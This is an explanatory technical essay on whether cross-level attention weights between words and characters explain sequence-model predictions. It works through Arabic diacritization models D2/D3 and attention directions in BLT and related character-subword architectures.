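# Reading cross-level attention between words and characters as an explanation of sequence models

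## Words, characters, attention and what counts as an explanation

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of items, such as letters or words, and makes predictions about them. Some sequence models process text at two levels, with one part of the network working on words or chunks of similar size and another on the characters or bytes inside them. Many of these models join the two parts with attention, which gives each item on one level a set of weights over the items on the other. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 that sets how much of an item's information passes across.

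Each attention weight belongs to a recognisable piece of text, so it is easy to read the weights as an explanation of what the model did. In *Deep Diacritization*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Gabr (2020) built a two-level model that restores missing vowel marks in Arabic, and they wrote that its cross-level attention "opens the door for network interpretability". Whether this attention makes the model interpretable depends on what the weights connect and on what counts as an explanation.

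### Why two levels

*Read* is spelled the same in the present and past tense, so a reader needs the neighbouring words to know how to pronounce it. Similarly, much of what a model has to predict about a character depends on the meaning and grammatical role of whole words, some of them far away. But a model that treats words as indivisible has no direct access to their spelling, stems or inflectional endings.

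Word-level models also struggle with rare and new words. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how language models split text, calls this the central weakness of such models. They have a fixed word list, and designers traditionally mapped every other word to a single "unknown" symbol. This does the most damage in languages with rich inflection, where one stem yields many forms and designers cannot simply discard the rare ones. Most current language models compromise with subwords, frequent fragments that combine into any word, but the survey warns that these may suit Arabic and Hebrew badly. Words in those languages often change form through their internal vowels, so they don't divide cleanly into fragments.

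Characters remove the vocabulary problem, since any new word is a string of known characters. But a sentence has several times as many characters as words, and Mielke and colleagues name the resulting slower training and inference as a major obstacle to character models. Byte sequences can be even longer, because the standard encoding stores a Latin letter in one byte and letters of many other scripts in several.

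A two-level model processes the sequence of words first, then handles the letters of each word separately, using the word-level result as context. It can process the letters of different words in parallel, so the longest chain of steps shrinks from roughly the number of words times the number of letters per word to the sum of the two. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured 34,996 words per second for a two-level network without attention and 2,466 for a comparable network that read each sentence as one string of characters.

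Newer language models use the same division of labour at much larger scale. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), character-and-word models of up to 7 billion parameters matched subword models trained with the same compute and handled corrupted input better. Word-level layers save compute, but they can make models worse at spelling. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained byte-level models that differed in how many layers worked on words, and scored them on CUTE, a benchmark of small spelling tasks such as inserting a character into a word. Among their 24-layer models, the one with every layer at the byte level averaged 76.6%. A model with 18 word-level layers, arranged much like the leading two-level systems, averaged 54.9%, though it trained twice as fast in less than half the memory. At least on these tasks, the loss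 depended heavily on which level the attention worked on. Among 12-layer models with ten layers split between the levels, one with byte-level attention and word-level feed-forward components (the parts of a layer that transform each position separately) scored 44.0%, and one with the reverse arrangement scored 2.6%.

### Vectors that already contain their context

The network represents each word or character as a vector, a list of numbers. To interpret attention weights, a reader has to know what information each vector contains, and it almost always contains information about more than one word.

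Take the recurrent network first. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give its simplest form as

h_t = g(U h_{t−1} + W x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the current item, h_{t−1} is the network's state after the previous item, U and W are learned matrices, and g is a nonlinear function. Each state feeds into the next, so the state at the twentieth word can still contain information from the first. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. A bidirectional LSTM runs one such network from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their two states at each position into one vector. The vector for the fifth word therefore contains information about the words before it and the words after it. Nearby words usually dominate, as Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in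 *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, pointed out about their own bidirectional encoder, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs better than distant ones.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. In its encoder, each position takes in information from every position in the layer below. In its decoder, which generates text, each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. After a single layer of either, each vector is a blend of information from different positions, as it is in a recurrent network.

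A vector of this kind is a contextual representation. It belongs to one item's position but also contains information from the items around it. For example, a model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" might predict "are" while placing a large weight on the vector for "cabinet". Although "cabinet" is singular, its vector may well encode that the subject is plural, and the model may be using that information. The weight applies to the whole vector, so it doesn't show which of the vector's contents mattered.

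### How attention computes its weights

Vaswani and colleagues define attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q are queries, one for each item that receives information. The rows of K and V are keys and values, one of each for every item that can supply it. The network compares a query with every key by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for each query is the weighted average of the values.

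Suppose a query scores 2, 1 and 0 against three keys. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the output is 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃. An item's key affects only the weight by which its value is multiplied. The transformer computes keys and values with separate learned transformations, so an item's key can match the query strongly while its value contributes very little to the output.

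The weights for each query always sum to 1, and softmax responds only to differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore produce the same weights as before, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, although no key now matches the query at all. A weight of 0.67 measures an item's relevance relative to its competitors, not its absolute relevance.

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, even when no token holds useful information. In transformers, the excess weight tends to fall on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes that token's value vector as near zero, so the heavy weight adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) links the pattern to softmax by experiment. Across 1,000 test inputs, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight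 on the first position wherever the task's trigger was absent. The same model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, solved the task about as well and formed no sink.

In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same sequence. In the encoder-decoder attention of translation models, the queries come from the text being generated, and the keys and values come from the source text. Cross-level attention takes its queries from one level, such as characters, and its keys and values from the other, such as words. An attention map is the table of weights for one input, with a row for each query and a column for each key, and people often draw it as a heatmap. One input can yield many maps. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention functions, or heads, in parallel in every attention layer, each with its own weights.

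### From alignment to heatmap

Researchers have read attention weights for as long as the mechanism has existed. Before 2014, neural translation systems typically encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it. Bahdanau and colleagues built a network that computed a new set of weights over the vectors of all the English words for each French word it produced. It used a small feed-forward network instead of a dot product to compute the scores, but the same softmax. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

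They called the result a soft alignment. It spreads each translated word's pairing over several source words in fractions, whereas a hard alignment pairs the word with particular source words. The weights looked right when drawn as greyscale grids. For "European Economic Area" they ran in reverse order, as the French *zone économique européenne* requires. For the *l'* of *l'homme* the model put weight on both "the" and "man", and a translator does need the noun to choose the article.

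They wrote that a weight reflects "the importance of the annotation", where "annotation" was their name for the contextual vector. When describing the grids, though, they wrote about which positions in the source sentence counted as more important. They did not comment on this step from vector to word, and the published evidence for it was four sentence pairs.

Two years later, *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) argued for its model partly on the grounds that attention weights could be read as an explanation. The network classifies documents, for example restaurant reviews by star rating. A bidirectional recurrent encoder turns the words of each sentence into contextual vectors, and attention takes a weighted average of these to give a sentence vector. A second encoder and attention layer combine the sentence vectors in the same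 way into a document vector, which goes to a classifier. The query at each level is a single learned vector shared by all documents, so attention operates within each level, not between levels. The paper says that attention gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Its heatmaps show sentence weights in red and word weights in blue, and words like "delicious" and "terrible" stand out.

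They had some evidence beyond the pictures. The weight on "good" tended to be low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weight on "bad" did the opposite. The weights therefore vary with context in a sensible direction, but this does not show that the classification depended on them. They also trained a version of the network with plain averages in place of learned weights, and its accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower across the six datasets. Because that version was trained separately, the comparison cannot show how much the attention model itself relied on its weights, but it does suggest that most of the accuracy came from the encoders.

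The idea still spread quickly. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), describes attention as a partial key to a network's behaviour but adds in the same sentence that it is not a reliable means of explanation. The dispute behind that caveat began in 2019.

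### What would count as an explanation

An attribution is a score for how much an input item contributed to a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these scores as a list a₁, …, aₙ, one for each of the n tokens in the input. One way to get the scores is to delete, mask or replace a token and measure how much the output changes. Another is to compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector. A third is to use the attention weights, which the model already computes when it makes the prediction. This takes almost no extra computation, which surely accounts for some of its popularity.

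A list of scores can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and separately by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how much the two can differ with an invented system that displays a heatmap beside each prediction. The system highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the predictions with sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, and their decisions improve. The heatmaps are useful, and they are plausible when the prediction is correct, but they are entirely unfaithful because the highlighted words were chosen at random.

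By this standard, the translation grids and the review heatmaps were mainly evidence of plausibility. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments "agree well with our intuition", which is a judgement of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also object to testing explanations against human-labelled correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong and would therefore score badly. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

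Someone who looks at an attention map usually wants to know whether a different input would have changed the prediction. If a map puts 0.7 of a letter's weight on the third word, the natural reading is that replacing that word could have changed the letter's prediction, while replacing a word with a weight of 0.01 would have made little difference. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, and one can test it by changing the words and running the model again. The weights alone are not enough to establish it, because the useful information in the third word's vector may have come from the second word, the third word's value vector may be close to zero, or the same information may reach the output along a bypass path, which avoids the attention.

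The question also needs to specify what "different" means. It might mean that the word is missing, blanked out, or replaced by another word of the same class, and a model can respond differently to each. Giving each word its own score raises a further problem. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heatmap explanations assume the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. Suppose a sentence contains two cues, and either one is enough to determine the ending of a noun. Changing either cue alone leaves the prediction the same, but changing both alters it. A reader who tests one word at a time will therefore find that neither cue made any difference.

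## A worked case: cross-level attention in an Arabic diacritization model

Written Arabic normally omits short vowels, which readers infer from the surrounding words and their knowledge of the language. Writers can add the vowels as diacritics, small marks above or below the letters, but do so mainly in religious texts, poetry and books for learners. Automatic diacritization restores the marks to plain text so that, for example, a speech synthesiser can pronounce it. AlKhamissi and colleagues built two networks for this task, D2 and D3, with cross-level attention from letters to words. The task suits a study of attention because Arabic grammar often determines which other word a letter's mark depends on, so a researcher can check the attention weights against the grammar.

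### The missing marks

Three diacritics stand for the short vowels: fatha for *a*, kasra for *i* and damma for *u*. Each has a variant, the tanwin, that adds an *n* at the end of a word (*an*, *in* or *un*). A sukun shows that no vowel follows the consonant. A shadda doubles the consonant and can appear on the same letter as a vowel or tanwin mark. That makes 15 possibilities for each letter: three vowels in four forms (plain, with tanwin, with shadda, with both), the sukun, the shadda alone, and no mark at all.

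Without the marks, many words are ambiguous. AlKhamissi and colleagues list five readings of the three-letter word *Elm*. The spelling follows Buckwalter transliteration, which gives every Arabic letter and mark its own Latin character. In this scheme, *E* is a consonant with no English equivalent, *~* is the shadda and *o* is the sukun.

| Reading of *Elm* | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Ealima* | he knew |
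| *Eulima* | it was known |
| *Eal~ama* | he taught |
| *Eilomu* | knowledge |
| *Ealamu* | flag |

These are only some of them. One program for analysing Arabic word forms, MADA, produces at least 13.

The marks inside a word mostly determine which word it is. The mark at the end, the case ending, usually depends on the word's role in the sentence, and therefore on other words. *Neural Arabic Text Diacritization* (Fadel, Tuffaha and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Arabic for "his book". The case ending is on the *b* of *kitab*, "book", not on the last letter, which is the pronoun "his". It is *u* in "this is his book", *a* in "he read his book" and *i* in "it's written in his book". Anyone examining the attention behind a case ending therefore first has to find the letter that carries it.

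### From word vectors to a diacritic

D2 first represents each word with a published fastText vector, pretrained on Arabic web pages. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM then runs over these vectors and produces a contextual vector f(w)_i for word i.

The letters come next. Letter j of word i has its own learned vector of 32 numbers, c_{i,j}. The network joins this to the vector of the word the letter belongs to, and a second bidirectional LSTM runs over the letters of that one word:

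g_{i,j} = g([c_{i,j}; f(w)_i])

The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end into one longer vector, g_{i,j}. This vector contains information about the letter, its neighbours inside the word, and the word itself. It also contains information about the rest of the sentence, because f(w)_i is contextual.

Only then does the attention operate. Each letter's vector supplies a query, and the keys and values come from the word vectors:

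f*_{i,j} = W^O(softmax(W^Q(g_{i,j}) · W^K(X)ᵀ / √d_K) · W^V(X))

This is the attention formula given earlier with its learned transformations written out. W^Q, W^K and W^V make the queries, keys and values, and W^O transforms the average. X contains the vectors of all the words except word i, so a letter cannot attend to its own word, whose vector it has already received. The weights must sum to 1, so they fall on the other words even when none of them matters, as for the first vowel of a word with only one possible reading.

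Finally, the network joins the two results into z_{i,j} = [g_{i,j}; f*_{i,j}], and a classifier turns this vector into probabilities for the 15 labels.

Information from another word can thus reach a letter in two ways. A verb can affect the ending of its object through f*, where the attention weights are visible, or through f(w)_i, because the word encoder may already have mixed information about the verb into the object's vector. This second route is a bypass path, and it seems to carry most of the information from other words. *A Context-Contrastive Inference Approach To Partial Diacritization* (ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi, 2024) reports that training D2 without the attention module raises its word error rate from 5.53% to 5.80%, whereas hiding the rest of the sentence from the finished model nearly quadruples its error rate on letters.

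D3 adds a decoder, an LSTM that runs forwards through the letters. At each letter it receives z_{i,j} and the label of the previous letter. Many Arabic texts already contain a few marks as hints, and the decoder lets the model use them. Where a writer has supplied a mark, D3 feeds that mark to the decoder in place of its own prediction, and its error rate falls as the share of marked letters rises. AlKhamissi and colleagues froze the encoders of D2 and trained only the decoder and the classifier, raising the share of correct previous labels in the decoder's input from 0 to 100% over ten rounds of training. When they supplied the correct labels from the start, the model relied on them too early.

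The network computes the attention before the decoder runs, so a hint can change D3's prediction for a letter without changing any weight in the attention map.

The models split long sentences into windows, which further complicates reading their attention as an explanation. Training uses windows of 10 words. Testing uses windows of 20, each starting two words after the last, so a word in the middle of a long sentence falls into ten windows. The model therefore predicts that word's marks ten times, each time with its own set of attention weights. The final output is the most frequent prediction, with ties broken at random. An attention map from one window corresponds to only one of these predictions, which may differ from the final output. The map also cannot show any influence from outside the window.

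During training, AlKhamissi and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the word vectors in each window with zeros and kept the positions of the missing words. Without this step, the share of wrong words rose from 5.53% to 5.71%. The step also matters for anyone who later wants to test the model by deleting words, because D2, unlike many networks, was trained on sentences with blanks in them.

### How much faster the two levels run

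For T_s words of T_w letters each, D2 needs about T_s + T_w sequential steps, while a network that reads the sentence as a single string needs T_s × T_w. The largest window AlKhamissi and colleagues allowed was 20 words of 13 letters, which takes D2 about 33 steps instead of 260.

The fourteenfold difference in speed reported earlier comes from comparing the two-level network with a single-level network of almost the same size, about 13.3 million parameters. Each pass through the training data took the two-level network 28 minutes and the single-level network 121. The single-level network needed fewer passes, 13 instead of 17, but its training still took about 26 hours, compared with 8. It also got more words wrong, 6.39% compared with 5.80%, so the hierarchy was faster without being less accurate. The two-level network in this comparison was D2 without its attention module, so these figures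 don't show how much of the time saved the attention would use up.

### The results of 2020 and the field since

Researchers score diacritization with two measures. The diacritic error rate, or DER, is the share of letters with the wrong label, and the word error rate, or WER, is the share of words with at least one such letter. Both often appear in a second version that ignores the last letter of each word, as a rough way of leaving out case endings. (It is rough because of words like "his book".)

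AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their models on a cleaned selection from Tashkeela, a large collection of diacritized texts. Fadel, Tuffaha and colleagues prepared this benchmark of 55,000 lines and about 2.3 million words in *Arabic Text Diacritization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

| Model | DER | WER | WER without last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadel and colleagues, benchmark training data | 2.60% | 7.69% | 4.57% |
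| D2 | 1.85% | 5.53% | 3.27% |
| D3 | 1.83% | 5.34% | 3.11% |
| Fadel and colleagues, extra training data | 1.69% | 5.09% | 2.91% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues presented D3 as the new state of the art, which is true among models trained only on the benchmark's own training set. D3 got 31% fewer words wrong than the previous best of these, which had a word error rate of 7.69%. A year earlier, Fadel and colleagues had already reached 5.09% with another 22.4 million words of training text and a network that processed sentences as plain strings of letters.

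The last column shows that about two in five of the words D3 gets wrong are wrong only in their last letter, mostly in case endings. These predictions depend most on other words, so attention to other words should be most informative here.

Newer systems have overtaken both models. In *Sadeed*, Aldallal, Chrouf and colleagues (2025) list two with WERs of 3.34% and 4.19% on the same test set, but warn that both were trained on a second selection from Tashkeela, which contains 34.6% of the test passages in full. Their own system, a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 4.49%. Its WER fell to 2.94% when they made the test set consistent in how it marks one pronunciation rule, so about a third of the errors had come from the answer key. Results this close to the limit of the data are weak evidence of which network is better.

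Tashkeela also consists almost entirely of classical Arabic. In *Advancing Arabic Diacritization*, Mohamed and Mubarak (2025) reached WERs of 3.12% and 2.70% on two test sets of modern news text, with scoring that accepts every valid way of marking a word. They used a plain four-layer character-level bidirectional LSTM, which beat both transformers they trained. When ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi rebuilt D2 from transformer layers, its WER on Tashkeela rose to 7.68%. So recurrent networks like D2's have performed fairly well against other specialised designs.

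General-purpose language models are now the stronger competition. Aldallal and colleagues built a benchmark, half classical and half modern, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a WER of 4.67% and their own system 13.74%. The comparison may slightly favour language models, because one of them produced the first drafts of many of the modern reference texts, which experts then corrected. But Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki (2026) found a similar result in *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?*, which compared 12 language models with four specialised systems. Many of the language models did better, although the smaller ones tended to alter the text itself.

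By November 2026 the best models had little trouble with the underlying grammar either. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, introduces 1,344 questions on choosing the right vowels for a word and 1,446 on its grammatical role in a sentence. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 97.27% correctly. Choosing among four options, as these questions require, is easier than marking every letter of a text, and the vowel questions leave out case endings. Some systems still had trouble with dialects. In *SHAMS* (2026), a benchmark of Levantine speech, they made many errors on Standard Arabic word endings that Levantine speakers do not pronounce.

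None of this progress has made the predictions easier to explain. SukounBERT.v2, a specialised system from 2026, cut error rates by more than 55% relative to leading models, but its developers concede that "its lack of interpretability remains a challenge", according to Arwah in *New AI model enables native speakers and foreign learners to read undiacritized*. D2 therefore remains worth studying. It is small and has a single attention module, and its designers published their interpretation of the attention weights.

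### Four attention maps

AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote that the module lets them "gauge the contribution of each word to each output diacritic". To find out whether D2 had learned the rules a human expert would use, they checked, for case endings, whether a word's largest attention weight was on its grammatical parent, the word that determines its case. They discuss four examples and describe the patterns in terms of whole words, although D2 computes separate weights for every letter.

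In the first example, a word follows the conjunction *w* ("and"), so it takes the same case as the word it is joined to. Its largest weight in the map is on the word just before the conjunction, where an expert would also look. In the second example, a noun follows a preposition, which determines the noun's case, and the noun's largest weight is on that preposition.

The other two maps follow the grammar less closely. In one, the word *zmylth*, "his colleague", comes after two prepositions, *<lY* ("to") and *mE* ("with"). Only *mE* governs it, but it gives both prepositions the same weight. The other map is for a sentence about someone who practises rowing and archery. The word for archery should depend on the verb, *tmArs*, but most of its weight goes to the word for rowing, an earlier object of the same kind.

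AlKhamissi and colleagues took the last pattern as a sign that the attention "is aware of grammatical rules", since it groups words with the same role. That reading is generous, because if a large weight on either the grammatical parent or another word with a similar role is evidence of grammar, it is hard to say which map would count against the idea. The two successful maps also have a simpler explanation. In both, the correct word is immediately before the noun or very close to it, so a network that always gave more weight to nearby words would produce much the same picture.

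Still, the attention in the two failures may have helped the model. Both prepositions put the following noun in the same case, and the two objects also share a case. A network that attends to the wrong preposition, or copies the ending of the earlier object, can still predict the right mark. If D2 works this way, the weights could accurately reflect a shortcut that grammar books don't describe. The maps alone can't distinguish this from the possibility that the weights had little effect on the prediction.

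One of the errors that AlKhamissi and colleagues collected comes from a sentence about a person who lacks the two means of ritual purification, "and his like". The word for "his like" should take its case from "person who lacks", two words back in the Arabic. The model instead gave it the ending that would be correct if it took its case from "the two means of purification", the word immediately before "and". In D2's successful map for "and", the word immediately before the conjunction also had a large weight. Giving a large weight to the preceding word looks like grammatical knowledge in that map, but it would produce the mistake here. We don't know whether it did, because the error analysis does not include the attention weights for this sentence.

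In another error, a colon introduces the quotation "heat or severe cold". The quotation begins a new sentence, so "heat" should end in *u*, but the model predicted *i*, as though the colon were not there. It then gave "cold" and "severe" the same wrong case. The three endings agree, as the grammar requires, so the model had evidently learned something about agreement even though it had misjudged where the sentence began. This evidence comes from the predictions and is firmer than anything in the four maps.

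Conjunctions remain difficult even for much stronger systems. Mohamed and Mubarak examined all 243 errors their best model made on the newer set of news articles. They found that 12% involved a word that followed a conjunction and should have matched an earlier word, and another 14% involved an adjective that could belong to more than one preceding noun. An attention map that reliably identified a word's grammatical parent would help diagnose these errors.

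AlKhamissi and colleagues described their four examples as patterns that recurred in their analysis, but did not count how often. They added that "not all sentences yield interpretable attention weights". Their list of future work includes making the weights more interpretable, perhaps by training on several tasks at once or on more data. They also left open how closely the weights match Arabic grammar overall. Researchers could measure this on sentences where linguists have already marked each word's grammatical parent.

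## Establishing which level attends to which

In D2 the queries come from the letters and the keys and values come from the words, so each row of an attention map shows how much weight one letter gives to each of the other words. Many two-level models do the reverse, or use both directions, and their heatmaps look much the same. Before interpreting a heatmap, a researcher needs to check the model's equations or code to see which level supplied the queries and which items each query could attend to.

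Direction matters because softmax normalises each query's weights separately. Suppose the letter *a* scores 2 against the first word and 0 against the second, while the letter *b* scores 4 and 3. If the letters supply the queries, *a* gives 0.88 of its weight to the first word. If the words supply the queries, with the same scores, the first word gives *a* only 0.12 of its weight because *b* scores higher. Reading a letter-to-word map down its columns therefore doesn't show which letters a word relied on.

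A mask determines which items a query can reach. The usual method adds a number to each score before the softmax:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

The mask M is 0 for a permitted pair and minus infinity for a forbidden one. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a forbidden item has a weight of exactly 0 for every input. If the mask permits only one item, that item's weight is always 1. These fixed weights result from the mask's design and give no information about what the model learned from the text.

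### Words and patches that query characters

The Chinese word 被打伤 (*bei-da-shang*), "to be wounded", consists of a passive marker, "hit" and "wound". Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Character and Word Information in Neural Machine Translation*, gave the encoder of a word-based translation system access to such parts through attention. For each source word l, the encoder, a recurrent network, first reads the word's own vector and produces a state h′_l. This state supplies the query for two separate attentions, one over the characters inside the word and one over all the other characters in the sentence. For the inside characters,

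e_{l,m} = v · tanh(W h′_l + U o_m)

α_{l,m} = exp(e_{l,m}) / Σ exp(e_{l,m′}), summing over the characters m′ of word l

where o_m is the vector for character m, and v, W and U are learned. The outside attention has the same form with its own parameters. A feed-forward layer combines the two weighted averages, and the encoder takes in the result before it moves to the next word.

The inside map for *bei-da-shang* can show how the word's attention is divided among the passive marker, "hit" and "wound". It can't show whether these characters mattered more than the rest of the sentence, because the inside weights and the outside weights each sum to 1. An inside weight of 0.5 can't be compared directly with an outside weight of 0.05, since outside weights tend to be smaller because they are spread over more characters. When a word has only one character, its inside weight is always 1.

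Unusually, the character vectors in this model are not contextual. To avoid the training difficulties and extra computation of another recurrent layer over the long character sequence, Chen and colleagues computed the attention directly from the character embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model stores for each character. A weight on a character therefore concerns that character alone, not its neighbours. The embeddings also contain no information about position, so every occurrence of a character has the same vector, score and weight. In English source text, the three *a*s in *banana* always have equal inside weights, so a map can show that the letter *a* had a large weight but cannot distinguish one *a* from another.

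Adding the character attention raised the average BLEU score for Chinese-to-English translation from 30.76 to 32.34. A control model with the same kind of attention over word embeddings reached only 31.26, so most of the gain came from the characters rather than the extra parameters. This is good evidence that the characters supplied useful information, but it does not validate any particular attention weight.

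A more recent design gives characters to a language model that otherwise works on subwords. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, named their paper after a question that language models often get wrong, how many *r*s there are in "strawberry". Their small model processes subword tokens in eight transformer layers. A separate one-layer transformer encodes the characters, and at each of the eight layers the tokens query the resulting character vectors. The mask is block-causal:

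M_{i,c} = 0 if character c belongs to token i or to an earlier token, and −∞ otherwise

The mask lets each token attend to its own characters and to those of earlier tokens, although the paper's introduction describes the module as letting each token attend to "its constituent characters". In "Strawberries are red and sweet", for example, the token for "sweet" can also place weight on the letters of "red". A map can therefore show whether a token drew on its own spelling or on that of earlier text. It can't show influence from later characters, because the mask blocks them so that the model has no access to the text it must predict.

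This mask also makes rows hard to compare, since each token can attend to more characters than the one before. If every token has four letters, the first token divides its weight among 4 characters and the tenth among 40, so the average weight per character is 0.25 in the first row and 0.025 in the tenth. A weight of 0.1 is therefore well below average in the first row but four times the average in the tenth.

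Cosma and colleagues tested the design on 19 artificial tasks. Twelve were at the character level, such as removing a letter from a sentence, and seven were at the word level, such as reversing the order of the words. Without the character module, models began to succeed at the character tasks only late in training, and later still when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With the module, they succeeded early whatever the vocabulary, even in settings where the plain model's accuracy stayed at zero. Performance on the word-level tasks changed much less. The advantage persisted on Wikipedia sentences split by the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. These results show that access to characters helped, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model used each token's own letters or those of earlier tokens.

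The best-known model with attention in this direction is BLT, introduced in *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024). It works on bytes, has no fixed vocabulary, and performed on par with Llama 3 models trained with the same compute, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. BLT groups consecutive bytes into patches, which replace words as the coarse level. A small separate language model estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and a new patch begins where the uncertainty passes a threshold. Predictable stretches therefore form long patches, and patches need not match words. In the name "George R.R. Martin", the *G* forms a patch of one byte, and the next patch runs from the *e* to the end of the name.

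BLT has a small byte-level encoder, a large transformer over patches and a small byte-level decoder. In the encoder, each patch queries the bytes:

P_l = P_{l−1} + W_o(softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V)

The query for patch j comes from its vector in P_{l−1}, the keys and values come from the byte vectors, and W_o is a learned matrix. The mask lets each patch attend only to its own bytes, so a map from the BLT encoder ranks the bytes inside one patch and shows nothing about other patches. For the long patch in the example, the map could show whether the *M* of "Martin" had more weight than the *e* of "George". For the one-byte patch *G*, the weight is 1 regardless of what the model has learned.

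The term P_{l−1} in the equation is a path that bypasses the attention. BLT initialises each patch's vector by pooling its bytes' vectors (taking the largest value in each entry), and the attention then adds to this vector. A byte with an attention weight near zero may still contribute through the pooled vector. The byte vectors also contain information from beyond the patch, so a ranking of bytes within a patch is not quite a ranking of the characters printed there.

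### Characters that query patches

The BLT decoder reverses the roles. The large transformer has by then produced an output vector o_j for each patch, and the decoder uses these vectors to predict the text one byte at a time:

B_l = D_{l−1} + W_o(softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V)

The queries now come from the byte vectors in D_{l−1}, and the keys and values come from the patch vectors o_j. This is the same direction as D2, and a reader who saw only the equation might expect a map of the patches each byte relied on.

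*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a mask that stops a byte from attending to the vector of its own patch unless it is the last byte in that patch. Every other byte attends to the vector of the previous patch. This is because BLT generates text from left to right, and a patch has no vector until all its bytes are known. For example, if the patches are "the ", "keys " and "are ", then when the model has read the *k* and has to predict the *e*, the newest patch vector available is the one for "the ". Within "keys ", only the final space can use the vector for "keys ", and it uses it to predict the *a* of "are".

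Each byte can thus attend to only one patch. The softmax still divides weight among k keys, because patch vectors are longer than byte vectors and BLT splits each one into k pieces the size of a byte vector. Pagnoni and colleagues accordingly count k keys per byte in their formula for the decoder's amount of computation, and k is 2 in their diagram of the model. A decoder map shows how a byte divided its weight among pieces of a single vector, and these pieces don't correspond to any stretch of text. To learn which earlier patches affected a byte, a researcher would have to study the self-attention of the large transformer, where patches attend to one another.

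A left-to-right decoder could use a wider mask that lets each byte attend to every completed patch, much as the mask in *The Strawberry Problem* allows attention to all earlier characters. Its attention map would then show how each byte's attention is divided among patches. In BLT, the large transformer handles attention across patches instead.

Kallini and colleagues kept this cross-level attention in a faster version of BLT, which fills in a block of future bytes in parallel. All the bytes in the block attend to the vector of the last patch before the block, so every row in this part of the attention map refers to the same patch. The faster version cuts the estimated memory traffic during generation by more than half, but its cross-level weights are no more informative than BLT's.

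### Attention in both directions

In *Learning Mutually Informed Representations for Characters and Subwords*, Wang, Hu and Gormley (2023) joined two pretrained models, one for subwords and one for characters, in what they called an entanglement model. Each model first encodes the sentence alone. One or more joint modules then exchange information between them, each with an attention layer in either direction:

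C^s = CoTrm(Q = H^s, K = H^c, V = H^c)

C^c = CoTrm(Q = H^c, K = H^s, V = H^s)

H^s and H^c are the vectors for the subwords and the characters, and CoTrm is a transformer layer that takes its queries from one level and its keys and values from the other. Then an ordinary self-attention layer operates within each level. The paper describes no mask between the levels, so a subword can attend to any character in the sentence, including characters in distant words.

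Each module produces two maps. The subword-to-character map shows which characters each subword attended to, and the character-to-subword map shows which subwords each character attended to. Each direction has its own learned matrices and softmax, so one map is not the transpose of the other. Both maps are harder to interpret in deeper modules. From the second module onwards, a character's vector already contains information from the subwords it attended to in the first, so a subword that places weight on a character may be receiving information about another subword.

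Some of these maps have no effect on the prediction, because the model predicts from only one side, either the subword vectors or the character vectors. When a model with a single module predicts from the subword side, the equations show that the result depends on C^s but not on C^c. The character-to-subword attention still produces weights, and a heatmap of them might look sensible, but changing them would not affect the prediction. With several modules, the same is true of the unused direction in the last module. Someone choosing a map to interpret should first trace it forward to the output.

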